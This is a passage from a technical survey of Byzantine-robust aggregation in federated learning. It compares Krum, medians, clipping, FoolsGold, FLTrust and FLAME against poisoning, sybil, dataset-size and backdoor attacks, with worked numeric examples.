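In the ten-client example with $f=1$, Krum scores each update using its seven nearest neighbours. The updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 all score 0.44, the lowest and highest honest updates score 1.40, and −59 scores about 25,000. If the server numbers the clients in increasing order of their updates, Krum returns 0.9.

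The condition $n>2f+2$ allows three Byzantine clients out of ten. Allouah and colleagues analysed a variant that uses one more neighbour and works for any $f$ below $n/2$. Both versions require the server to compare every pair of updates, so the running time grows with $n^2d$. This is no problem for ten hospitals, but a round with 6,500 phones has about 21 million pairs.

Krum discards every client's update but one. Blanchard and colleagues therefore suggested running it repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, and averaging the $m$ selected updates. They also mentioned a faster version, now usually called Multi-Krum, that computes the scores once and averages the $m$ best-scoring updates, but they left its robustness as an open question. In the example, Multi-Krum with $m=9$ averages all nine honest updates and returns exactly 1.

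Practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum although nobody had proved it robust. Bareilles and colleagues supplied a proof under the later definition. When the server keeps $m=n-f$ updates, the upper bound is

$$\kappa^* \le \frac{1}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}+\frac{f}{\sqrt{n-f}}\right)^2$$

For ten clients, one of them Byzantine, this gives 2.6. They also show that Multi-Krum cannot do better than $4f/(n-2f)$ when $n > 3f$, which is 0.5 here. In one bad case, one honest client sends −1, eight send 0, and the Byzantine client sends a number just below 1. Multi-Krum discards the −1 as the update furthest from the rest, and returns about 0.11 instead of the honest average of −0.11.

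The corresponding range for Krum is 0.8 to 6.6. The two ranges overlap, so the bounds alone don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case, although it did better in several experiments. The upper bound for Multi-Krum is also loose when there are few Byzantine clients. With $f=0$, Multi-Krum keeps every update and is the same as the average, whose true coefficient is 0, but the formula gives 1. When Byzantine clients are rare, Multi-Krum's upper bound is lower than Krum's only if the server keeps more than about 17% of the updates.

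### The geometric median and RFA

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, it treats each update as a whole, but the two are the same when there is only one parameter. In the example, every point from 0.9 to 1.0 minimizes the total distance, and by convention the median is the midpoint, 0.95.

The average minimises the sum of squared distances instead, which gives distant updates more influence. Each update in effect pulls the result towards itself. With averaging, the pull is proportional to the update's distance from the result, so −59 pulls very hard, whereas with the geometric median the pull is the same at any distance.

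Robust federated averaging (RFA), a method by Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, uses a weighted geometric median:

$$\min_z \sum_k p_k \|z-\Delta_k\|$$

The geometric median generally has no closed-form solution, so the server approximates it with Weiszfeld's method. Starting from a point $z$, the server takes a weighted average of the updates, with each weight divided by the update's distance from $z$. It then repeats the calculation from the new point. RFA uses a smoothed version that avoids dividing by zero. In the ten-client example, the unsmoothed method starts from the plain average of −5 and reaches 0.26 after one pass and 0.83 after two.

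Each pass takes time proportional to $nd$, and if all weights are equal, the rule tolerates any number of Byzantine clients below half. Because a pass consists only of sums, clients could compute their own distances and submit the weighted vectors through secure aggregation. But a Byzantine client could then lie about its distance, so the server would have to trust the clients' distance calculations.

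Other rules lie between the average and the geometric median. With the Huber loss, an update's pull on the result grows with its distance from the result up to a threshold and stays constant beyond it. With a threshold of 1, the result in the example is 0.89. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) uses a loss that stops growing at the threshold, so updates beyond it have no pull. With the same threshold, the result is exactly 1. A low threshold would also exclude updates from honest clients with unusual data.

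### Bulyan

Rules that compare whole updates can miss a large error in a single entry when updates have many entries. Suppose an update has a million entries, and each varies among honest clients with a standard deviation of 0.001. Two honest updates are then about 1.41 apart. An update that equals the honest average except for an error of 1 in one entry is also about 1.41 from each honest update. Krum may therefore select it, although that entry is wrong by a thousand standard deviations.

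Bulyan, a rule by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, combines the two kinds of comparison. It first runs Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates. For each entry, it then drops $2f$ extreme values, which removes the false entry in the example above, and averages the rest. With ten clients and $f=1$, it selects eight updates and averages six values per entry.

Bulyan has a much stricter requirement of $n\ge4f+3$, which leaves at least three values per entry to average. It can thus tolerate only one Byzantine client out of ten. The distances between updates don't change as Krum removes the winners, so the server needs to compute them only once, and for large models Bulyan takes about as much computation as Krum.

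### Comparing the guarantees

The table below assumes ten clients with equal weights. Its last column gives the best upper bounds that Allouah et al. and Bareilles et al. report for one Byzantine client.

| Rule | Byzantine clients tolerated | Running time grows with | Upper bound on $\kappa^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 | $nd$ | 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 4 | $nd\log n$ | 0.84 |
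| Geometric median | 4 | $nd$ per pass | 5.1 |
| Krum | 3, or 4 for the variant | $n^2d$ | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, nine updates kept | 3, or 4 for the variant | $n^2d$ | 2.6 |
| Bulyan | 1 | $n^2d$ | not given |

Another advantage of the trimmed mean is that its $\kappa$ goes to zero as the share of Byzantine clients does, which isn't true of the medians or Krum. Suppose five honest clients send −1, five send 1, and a single Byzantine client also sends 1. The honest average is 0, but both medians and Krum return 1, because the Byzantine client puts 1 in the majority. The trimmed mean with one value cut at each end returns 0.11. With 500 honest clients on each side, the medians and Krum would still return 1, while the trimmed mean would be very close to 0.

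These coefficients describe the worst possible input, so they don't rank the rules reliably in practice. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, described below, the plain trimmed mean did worse than the geometric median under the most damaging attack, even though its bound is much better.

### What happens to the aggregation weights

The theory behind most of these rules assumes that all clients have the same number of examples, so the rules omit FedAvg's weights $n_k/n$. Yin and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. A server that replaces FedAvg's average with the ordinary median or trimmed mean therefore also stops weighting clients by their number of examples and counts them all equally. Krum cannot use weights even if the server has them, because it returns a single client's update.

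Median-based rules can also use FedAvg's weights. To compute a weighted median, the server sorts the values, adds up their clients' weights, and takes the value at which the total reaches one half. RFA already includes the weights in its geometric median. However, the tolerance of a weighted rule depends on the share of the data that Byzantine clients hold rather than their share of the clients, so a single client with more than half the data can control the result.

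Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested this on medical datasets collected at separate institutions. One is a set of skin images from six centres, the largest of which holds 53.4% of the training images. Even when every centre was honest, the weighted median and the weighted geometric median essentially copied this centre's update in every round, so the other five centres had almost no influence.

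When the largest centre turned malicious, accuracy fell partly because its honest data were missing. Malkani measured this effect separately by training without the centre, and attributed only the remaining loss to the attack:

| Rule | Loss from the attack without weights | Loss from the attack with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 3.8 points | 25.1 points |
| Geometric median | 3.3 points | 19.5 points |
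| Trimmed mean | 2.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Multi-Krum | none | 1.7 points |

The weighted trimmed mean and Multi-Krum remained robust because Malkani applied the weights only after these rules had chosen which values or updates to keep. The rules made that choice by counting clients, then took a weighted average of what remained. The weighted medians instead used the weights to determine the middle value.

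Weighting can also help an attacker that holds less than half the data. In a cancer dataset from six regions, the largest region held 28.6% of the patients. When that region was the attacker, weighting increased the damage to the geometric median from 6.9 to 14.5 points.

With honest clients, dropping the weights from the average lowered accuracy on the skin images by 5.2 points. Malkani recommends applying weights only after the selection step, or using a clipping rule without weights. The experiments covered only simple models trained on fixed features, and they relied on hospitals reporting their true dataset sizes, which an attacker could misreport.

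Zhao, Yu and Wan's *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* allows for unequal datasets in its theory. A Huber loss handles unequal datasets more gently than a weighted median does. If the server multiplies each client's loss by $p_k$, a large client has more influence than a small one, but its influence is limited to $p_k$ times the threshold. A client with more than half the weight can still outweigh all the others combined, so the Huber loss doesn't remove the problem with the largest skin centre.

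The number of clients also matters. The real medical collaborations in the benchmark Malkani used have two to six members, too few for Bulyan. With four hospitals, Krum cannot tolerate even one Byzantine client, and a trimmed mean that cuts one value at each end equals the median.

### Small errors that add up

The main objection to these rules is that they limit the error in a single round, but errors accumulate over thousands of rounds. Byzantine clients can coordinate on small deviations that stay within the normal spread of honest updates, so no rule can reliably filter them out in one round. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed in 2019 that such attacks defeat many robust rules, as did Xie, Koyejo and Gupta in separate work that year.

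Random noise from honest clients does less harm than errors of the same size that always point the same way, because its direction changes each round and the errors partly cancel. If each round has a random error of size 0.05, the total error after 1,000 rounds is typically about 1.6, compared with 50 if every error points the same way. The definition of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness permits both cases because it limits the size of each error but not its direction.

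Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness affects every rule that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds. This includes all the rules described so far. For any such rule, they construct a strongly convex problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

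where $\delta$ is the Byzantine share of clients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients, and $\mu$ a measure of how steeply the loss curves. On a bowl-shaped loss, honest gradients push back harder as the model drifts away from the optimum, so the error eventually levels off. The flatter the bowl, the further the model drifts first. More training does not remove this error, but less noisy honest gradients reduce it.

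### Reducing the spread with momentum

One remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum. With $g_t$ for the client's gradient in round $t$ and $\beta$ for a number between 0 and 1, it sends

$$v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t$$

This average partly cancels random noise but preserves a consistent bias. If the true gradient changes slowly and the noise is independent from round to round, the noise's standard deviation is eventually multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$. Honest clients' momentums then vary 23% as much as their gradients with $\beta=0.9$, and 7% as much with $\beta=0.99$. Byzantine clients must therefore stay much closer to the honest ones to avoid detection. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that combining momentum with a suitable robust rule makes training converge despite attacks coordinated over time.

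Farhadkhani and colleagues tested momentum combined with aggregation rules on image recognition, with five Byzantine clients out of 15 or 25. With momentum at $\beta=0.99$, the rules that met their definition consistently reached about the same accuracy as averaging without an attack. Without momentum, some attacks seriously reduced the accuracy of the same rules. A rule that didn't meet the definition failed on CIFAR-10 even with momentum.

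Momentum averages gradients over many past rounds, so it lags behind the current gradient. A larger $\beta$ brings the honest clients' momentum vectors closer together but can move all of them further from the true gradient.

It also requires clients to take part repeatedly. Like SCAFFOLD, it therefore suits hospitals better than phones. Karimireddy and colleagues prove their theorem under the assumption that the same clients remain Byzantine throughout. They show that if different clients can be Byzantine in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those that use history.

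### Mixing updates before aggregation

Momentum reduces random noise but not the lasting differences between clients with non-IID data. Mixing the updates with one another before applying a robust rule can reduce both.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing in a separate paper. It randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group, and passes these averages to the robust rule in place of the original updates. With groups of two, the variance among honest inputs falls by about half. But a Byzantine client can corrupt its group's average, so the share of corrupted inputs can be double the share of Byzantine clients. If ten clients form five pairs, honest pairs remain the majority only when at most two pairs contain a Byzantine client.

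Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing because it reduces the variance only on average, and an unlucky division into buckets can leave the server worse off. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule.

In the ten-client example, the nine updates nearest to any honest update, counting itself, are the nine honest ones, so each honest update is replaced by their average, 1. The update of −59 becomes −5.71, the average of itself and the eight honest values closest to it. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return 1. Real honest and malicious updates are rarely this easy to separate, especially if the attackers stay within the spread of the honest updates.

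Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

With one Byzantine client out of 100, mixing lowers the bound for the median from 4.1 to 0.41. With one out of ten, it raises the bound slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4, so the theory does not guarantee an improvement for such a small group. Mixing also requires the server to compare all pairs of updates, which takes about as much computation as Krum.

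They tested both methods on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. All honest clients used momentum. The table shows the accuracy under the worst of five attacks, taking the best point reached during training:

| Rule | No mixing | Bucketing | Nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
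| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Nearest-neighbour mixing helped every rule, but bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst result. Under the most damaging attack, even the best combination fell 19 points short of the 98.0% reached by training without Byzantine clients. The gains are much larger than one would expect from the bound for four Byzantine clients out of 17, another sign that worst-case coefficients are a poor guide to the size of an effect.

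Later theory has extended both the definition of robustness and the mixing step. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) defines a general class of mixing methods that includes nearest-neighbour mixing and proposes a new one with better guarantees. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) removes the squares from the definition to study losses whose slope can change faster where it is steeper. It proves that the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median also satisfy this version.

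## Averaging with limits on each client's influence

A server can also keep FedAvg's weighted average but limit each client's influence on it by capping the length of each update, the weight of each client, or both. This leaves some influence to honest clients with unusual data, but also to attackers.

### Norm clipping

In norm clipping, the server sets a maximum length $T$ and scales down any longer update before averaging:

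$$\bar\Delta_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{T}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

If the limit on an update's length is 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8) and keeps its direction. Updates shorter than the limit don't change.

No clipped update is longer than $T$, so client $k$ adds at most

$$\|p_k \bar\Delta_k\| \le p_k T$$

to the average. The lemma of Blanchard and colleagues no longer applies, because the attacker can't make up for a small weight with a long vector. In the ten-client example, a limit of 1.5 leaves the nine honest updates alone and turns −59 into −1.5. The average is then (9 − 1.5)/10 = 0.75, compared with −5 without clipping and 1 for the honest clients alone.

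With clipping, a client with a small weight can move the average only slightly. One phone among 6,500 with equal weights can add at most 0.00023 in a round. But it can do so in every round it takes part in, and other attackers can add to its effect. Clients with a combined weight of 0.1 can move the model by 0.15 per round, so they could move it by 6 in 40 rounds if the honest clients' updates didn't counteract theirs. Clipping therefore prevents an attacker from replacing the whole model with one huge update, but it doesn't prevent a slower attack.

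The server could instead reject every update longer than $T$. Sun and colleagues treat rejection and clipping as equivalent against a strong attacker, because an attacker who knows the limit would stay below it. Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure the length of a single update, so clients would have to prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough. Sun and colleagues describe doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

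### Choosing the limit

Attackers can still move the average too far if the limit is too high, but a limit that is too low also shortens honest updates. If the limit in the example were 0.5, every honest client would count as 0.5 and the average would be 0.4.

The right limit also changes during training, because honest clients' updates become shorter as the model improves. A limit that suits the first rounds may be far too loose in the late rounds, when inserted backdoors tend to last longest.

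Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) proved in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that if a server clips with any fixed limit before applying an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, the combination is no longer $(f,\kappa)$-robust for any $\kappa$. For example, suppose all nine honest clients send 10 and the limit is 1.5. The honest updates have no variance, so a robust rule must return exactly 10, but after clipping it returns 1.5.

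Their method, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), takes the limit from the updates themselves. With $n$ clients and up to $f$ Byzantine ones, the server computes

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor$$

and shortens the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest. Since $k$ is at least $f$ when fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, the $k+1$ longest updates include at least one honest one. No clipped update can be longer than that one. With ten clients and $f=1$, ARC shortens only −59, to −1.4.

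ARC then passes the updates to a robust rule instead of averaging them. It raises the rule's robustness coefficient by at most $2f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.25 here. By this bound, ARC slightly weakens the guarantee, but it did better in experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 15 clients, using nearest-neighbour mixing and a trimmed mean. With three Byzantine clients and very uneven data, the best of four fixed limits was 2. With even more uneven data, 20 was much better, and with a fourth Byzantine client, accuracy at a limit of 2 fell below 50%. ARC matched or beat the best fixed limit in each case. All the attacks were meant to lower overall accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors.

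*Learning from History*, by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, proposes centred clipping, in which the server clips each update's difference from a reference point, such as the previous round's result, instead of the update itself. With a reference point of 1 and a limit of 0.5, the ten-client average is 0.95. If the reference point is good, the server can use a much tighter limit.

Any clipped average still includes the attacker's shortened update, which biases the result. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* criticises centred clipping for this bias, so its own rule excludes distant updates.

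### Clients that lie about their dataset size

Once the server limits the length of updates, an attacker has more reason to increase its own aggregation weight. This is easy in FedAvg because the weights are proportional to the dataset sizes that clients report, which the server usually can't check.

Suppose each of the ten clients holds 100 examples, but the attacker declares 10,000. Its weight rises from 10% to about 92%. If the server caps declared sizes at 200, the weight is about 18%. The table shows what happens if the server also clips updates at 1.5:

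| Weights based on | Attacker's weight | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| True sizes | 10% | 0.75 |
| Declared sizes | 92% | −1.29 |
| Declared sizes, capped at 200 | 18% | 0.55 |
| Equal weights | 10% | 0.75 |

Clipping without a check on the weights thus fails to keep the average positive, although nine of the ten clients are honest.

Even if the server could count each client's examples, that wouldn't solve the problem. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) note in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that an attacker can generate more data or copy the same examples many times.

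False dataset sizes also defeat robust rules that use weights. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, trained models on MNIST and on Shakespeare's plays while a single attacker declared 10 million examples. The models quickly lost accuracy under the average, the weighted median and the weighted trimmed mean. The theory behind the weighted rules assumes that attackers hold a limited share of the total weight, but attackers who report their own weight can exceed that limit.

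### Caps and equal weights

Portnoy and colleagues proposed a way to choose the cap. The server decides what share $\alpha$ of the clients may be Byzantine and what share $\alpha^*$ of the total weight the aggregation rule can tolerate from them. It then picks the highest cap $U$ for which

$$\frac{\text{sum of the } \alpha K \text{ largest values of } \min(n_k, U)}{\text{sum of all } K \text{ values of } \min(n_k, U)} \le \alpha^*$$

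Even if the attackers are the clients with the largest declared sizes, their combined weight can't exceed the tolerated weight. In the example, with $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\alpha^* = 30\%$, the cap is 385. To tolerate two attackers instead of one, the server has to lower the cap to 242. When there are too many clients to query them all, the server can check the condition on a random sample, with a small chance of error.

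Portnoy and colleagues compared using clients' declared dataset sizes as they are, capping them, and ignoring them. When every client was honest, capping was about as accurate as using the true sizes. Ignoring sizes lowered accuracy, especially with the median. When attackers declared huge datasets, capping preserved accuracy if the server also used the median or the trimmed mean. Their cap allowed 10% of the clients to hold up to half the weight, which is far too much for a plain average without clipping.

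The paper's datasets were very unbalanced, which favours the cap over equal weights. The paper describes ignoring dataset sizes as a viable option when clients have similar amounts of data.

A cap also reduces the weight of honest clients with a lot of data. If one of the ten clients really has 10,000 examples, a cap of 200 makes each of its examples count one-fiftieth as much as an example from any other client. If all clients are weighted equally, each of its examples counts one-hundredth as much.

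Equal weights remove any benefit from overstating dataset size, but they give clients with very little data as much weight as any other client. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, call lying about dataset size a weight attack and describe two versions. An attacker may claim far more data than anyone else, or it may have very little data and claim a normal amount. They tested only the second, which they consider more practical because the declared size doesn't stand out.

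The tests used 20 clients and CIFAR-10. Honest clients had 2,500 images each, attackers had 100, and all updates got the same weight. When 40% of the clients were attackers, accuracy under Multi-Krum fell by about 20%, whereas two standard attacks reduced it by only 2–5%. With 50% attackers, Multi-Krum reached about 20% accuracy. The median did better, but its accuracy was still 10% below that of training without attackers.

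These clients neither mislabelled images nor altered their updates, so equal weights can't prevent the attack. But the results probably overstate the harm from the false sizes, because some of the lost accuracy must come from missing data. With ten attackers, the clients hold 26,000 images in total, compared with 50,000 if all 20 were honest.

Another approach links a client's weight to its length limit. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) uses the fact that a gradient computed on more examples contains less random noise. If all clients draw from the same source, an honest client's gradient on $n_k$ examples should be about $1/\sqrt{n_k}$ as far from the true gradient as one computed on a single example. The server can therefore set a tighter limit for clients that declare more data. If the limit shrinks at this rate, a client's maximum influence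 grows only with $\sqrt{n_k}$, so declaring 100 times as many examples increases it tenfold instead of a hundredfold. With non-IID data, however, a large, honest hospital can send a gradient far from the others because its patients are unusual, and the tight limit would then reduce its influence.

### Weights based on similarity between clients

Equal weights also let an attacker gain influence by registering many fake clients, known as sybils. Fung and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST with ten honest clients that each held images of a different digit. The attacker's clients held images of ones labelled as sevens. With one fake client, the model classified 35.9% of ones as sevens. Adding a second raised this to 96.2%, because the two fake clients outweighed the only honest client with ones.

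Their defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Scaling an update doesn't change its angle, so an attacker can't hide a resemblance by making one update longer. The method works as follows:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, since the updates of a single round are noisy.
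2. It computes the similarity between every pair of these sums and finds each client's highest similarity to any other client.
3. If a client resembles another client that has an even closer match elsewhere, the server reduces the similarity it counts against the former. This protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
4. Each client's provisional weight is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server rescales these weights so that the largest is 1, and then pushes them towards 0 or 1.

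The last step uses the formula

$$\alpha_k \leftarrow \ln\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k} + 0.5$$

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. A provisional weight below 0.38 becomes 0, and one above 0.62 becomes 1. Two sybils with a similarity of 0.95 have provisional weights of about 0.05, so the server ignores both.

FoolsGold doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers. It stopped an attack by 990 sybils on a system with ten honest clients, because more sybils produce more evidence of similarity. It did worst against a single attacker, because there were no other attackers with similar updates. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum.

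FoolsGold assumes that attackers' updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. Two branches of the same hospital might break this assumption by sending similar updates. Attackers can also break it by adding a random vector to one update and subtracting it from another. If two attackers both want to send (1, 0), they can send (1, 5) and (1, −5) instead. The sum is still (2, 0), but their cosine similarity falls from 1 to −0.92. To make this harder, FoolsGold can compare only the parameters that matter for the model's predictions.

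Evidence is mixed on how much FoolsGold depends on differences between clients' data. Fung and colleagues found that it worked on image data whether or not the honest clients had similar data. In later tests against a stealthier backdoor attack, it worked on Reddit posts, which differ greatly between users, but failed completely on CIFAR-10 images distributed at random.

FoolsGold also requires access to individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises FoolsGold's quadratic number of comparisons and the memory needed to store the clients' models. A phone that takes part in only two rounds also leaves almost no history to compare.

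### Weights based on trusted data

*FLTrust* (2020) has the server collect a small, clean dataset of its own, called the root dataset. In each round, the server trains on this dataset and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score, the cosine between the client's update and $\Delta_0$, with negative values set to 0. It also rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages the results with the trust scores as weights:

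$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j c_j}\sum_k c_k \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\Delta_k, \qquad c_k = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0))$$

An update that points 60 degrees away from the server's gets a score of 0.5, and one that points more than 90 degrees away gets 0. The result is never longer than $\Delta_0$, so nobody has to choose a clipping limit. Clients also don't need to report how much data they have.

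According to *FLTrust*, models trained this way under attack, with a large fraction of malicious clients, were as good as FedAvg's without an attack.

The method therefore depends on how closely the root dataset resembles the clients' data. A company can't easily assemble such a dataset for a keyboard model in a language for which it has no typed text. An honest client whose data differ greatly from the root dataset may also get a score of 0, even though federated learning is meant to use such data.

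Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, turn deviating updates towards the server's direction instead of only reducing their weight. This keeps some of the information in those updates, but the method still needs a clean root dataset at the server.

### Learning the weights during training

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat the weights as quantities to learn along with the model:

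$$\min_{w,\,p} \sum_k p_k F_k(w)$$

The weights $p_k$ must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap $t$, and at most $s$ of them may be above zero. Without the cap, minimizing the weighted loss would put all the weight on the client whose data are easiest to fit. With ten clients and up to one attacker, setting $t = 1/9$ and $s = 9$ forces the server to drop one client and weight the rest equally. A higher cap lets the nonzero weights differ.

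To update the weights, the server takes a trial step with the current weights and asks all clients for their loss and gradient at the resulting model. It then shifts weight towards clients whose loss is low and whose gradients agree with those of the others. Each training step takes two exchanges instead of one, but Parsa and colleagues report that training needs fewer steps. The method is meant for organisations that take part in every round, and the server has to know an upper limit on the number of attackers.

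It also assumes that the clients hardest to fit together with the rest are malicious. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are all honest, but the server allows for one attacker by setting $t = 1/2$ and $s = 2$. Ann and Ben can reach an average loss of 1 with a prediction of 3 words, while any pair that includes Cara has an average loss of at least 4. The server therefore drops Cara, who writes the longest messages. Agnostic federated learning would instead raise her weight.

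### Clipping and noise against backdoors

An attacker can add a backdoor without moving the model far, so limits on each update's length and weight may not stop it. Sun and colleagues tested clipping against attackers who knew the limit and trained their backdoored model to stay within it. They used the handwritten digits described earlier, with one attacker in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2.

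A limit of 3 largely stopped the attack and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but it helped to combine that limit with random noise, which the server adds to every parameter after clipping. The noise is meant to blur the small, precise changes that encode a backdoor, while honest clients keep reinforcing what the model should learn. Sun and colleagues used much less noise than differential privacy would require, and they give no general method for choosing the amount.

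*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated this experiment. Backdoor accuracy reached about 88% without a defence and 16% with a limit of 5 and added noise. These defences were less effective on text. Clipping alone left backdoor accuracy at 60–70% for three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments, and clipping plus noise left it at about 35% in a model that classified tweets as positive or negative.

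Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. With weaker settings, their attack still worked if attackers made up at least 5% of the clients in a round. The attack in the digits experiment was easier to stop, partly because honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the targeted sevens.

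### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, used inputs that honest clients almost never have. One of their backdoors made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes, but none from Southwest. As with the rare trigger sentences on Reddit, honest training does little to correct the error, so an attacker who stays below the clipping limit in every round can eventually plant the backdoor through small changes that build up.

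They also proved, for a simple type of network and under certain conditions, that a backdoor exists whenever small changes to an input can fool the model. The parameter change that creates the backdoor need not be large. Its maximum length grows with the size of those input changes and with the square root of the number of backdoor examples. Almost all neural networks are vulnerable to small input changes, so a length limit alone is unlikely to exclude every backdoor.

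In the experiments, attackers made up as little as 0.5–1% of all clients. When they kept their updates small, the backdoors survived clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA. Krum sometimes helped the attacker by selecting the backdoored update and discarding all the honest ones. The attack was weaker when honest clients had correctly labelled examples of the rare inputs, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of those examples. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the attack defeats every defence.

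Stronger defences can harm honest clients with rare data. In one test, an honest client held 588 correctly labelled images of another airline's planes. Krum kept out the attacker, but it also rejected this client for being too different. As a result, the model classified those planes poorly. More noise could also stop the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on Southwest planes more than on ordinary images.

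### Filtering, clipping and noise together

The best reply to this objection so far combines several defences, so that each can be mild. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) use four steps in each round:

1. The server compares the directions of all the clients' models and looks for a group of similar ones that contains more than half of the clients. It discards every model outside this group.
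2. It sets the clipping limit to the median length of all the updates, including the discarded ones, and shortens any longer update in the group.
3. It averages the remaining updates with equal weights, because clients could lie about their dataset size.
4. It adds noise in proportion to the clipping limit.

If more than half of the clients are honest, the median update length can't exceed the length of the longest honest update, so attackers can't raise the limit at will. The limit also falls as honest updates become shorter.

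In the ten-client example, the first step removes −59 because it points the opposite way. The median length is 1.05, and the nine honest updates average 0.91 after clipping, before noise is added. If the attacker sent 59 instead, the first step would keep it because its direction looks normal, but clipping would reduce it to 1.05 and the average would be 0.93. Both averages are a little below 1 because clipping shortens about half of all updates, most of them honest.

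Filtering and clipping reduce the noise needed to remove a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a model that detects attacks in network traffic, with 40 malicious clients out of 100. With noise alone, removing the backdoor completely required a noise level of 0.10, and ordinary accuracy fell to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, a noise level of 0.01 was enough, and ordinary accuracy was 100%.

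Noise and clipping also help when the filter fails. When attackers varied the amount of poisoned data so that their models resembled the honest ones, filtering alone left backdoor accuracy at 100%. The complete method reduced it to 0%, although the filter still missed most of the attackers. The accompanying proof that enough noise removes backdoors applies only to linear models, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

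FLAME, which combines clipping with filtering and noise, reduced the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' rare-input backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 42.8% to 4.0%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 84.3% to 79.3%. The combination can therefore suppress such backdoors even though they can survive clipping alone.

The defence fails if more than half of the clients in a round are malicious. It can also discard almost half of the honest clients when their data differ strongly. In a test on CIFAR-10, the filter made more mistakes as the data became more uneven, but ordinary accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. Nguyen and colleagues note that the drop was small because they measured it in a round when the model had nearly finished training.

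## How FedAvg is used as a baseline

Papers that propose a defence nearly always compare it with FedAvg, the method most people would otherwise use. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning software platforms. All 14 offer FedAvg, but only three list a robust aggregation rule such as Krum among their security features.

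### Three roles in one experiment

Researchers usually use FedAvg in three ways when they test a robust aggregation method. They train a model with FedAvg and only honest clients as an attack-free reference, which shows how good the model could be. They also run FedAvg undefended with attackers present to measure how much harm the attack does. Finally, they build the robust method on FedAvg's training loop, keeping its client selection and local training and replacing only the averaging step.

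*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) uses plain FedAvg as a baseline for a robust aggregation rule. The attack-free reference reached an accuracy of 0.84. With a quarter of the clients Byzantine, FedAvg levelled off at 0.65–0.68, while the robust rule in the same loop reached 0.767, recovering a little over half of the lost accuracy. Adding noise for privacy reduced accuracy to about 0.65, no better than undefended FedAvg.

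### Three differences between four accuracies

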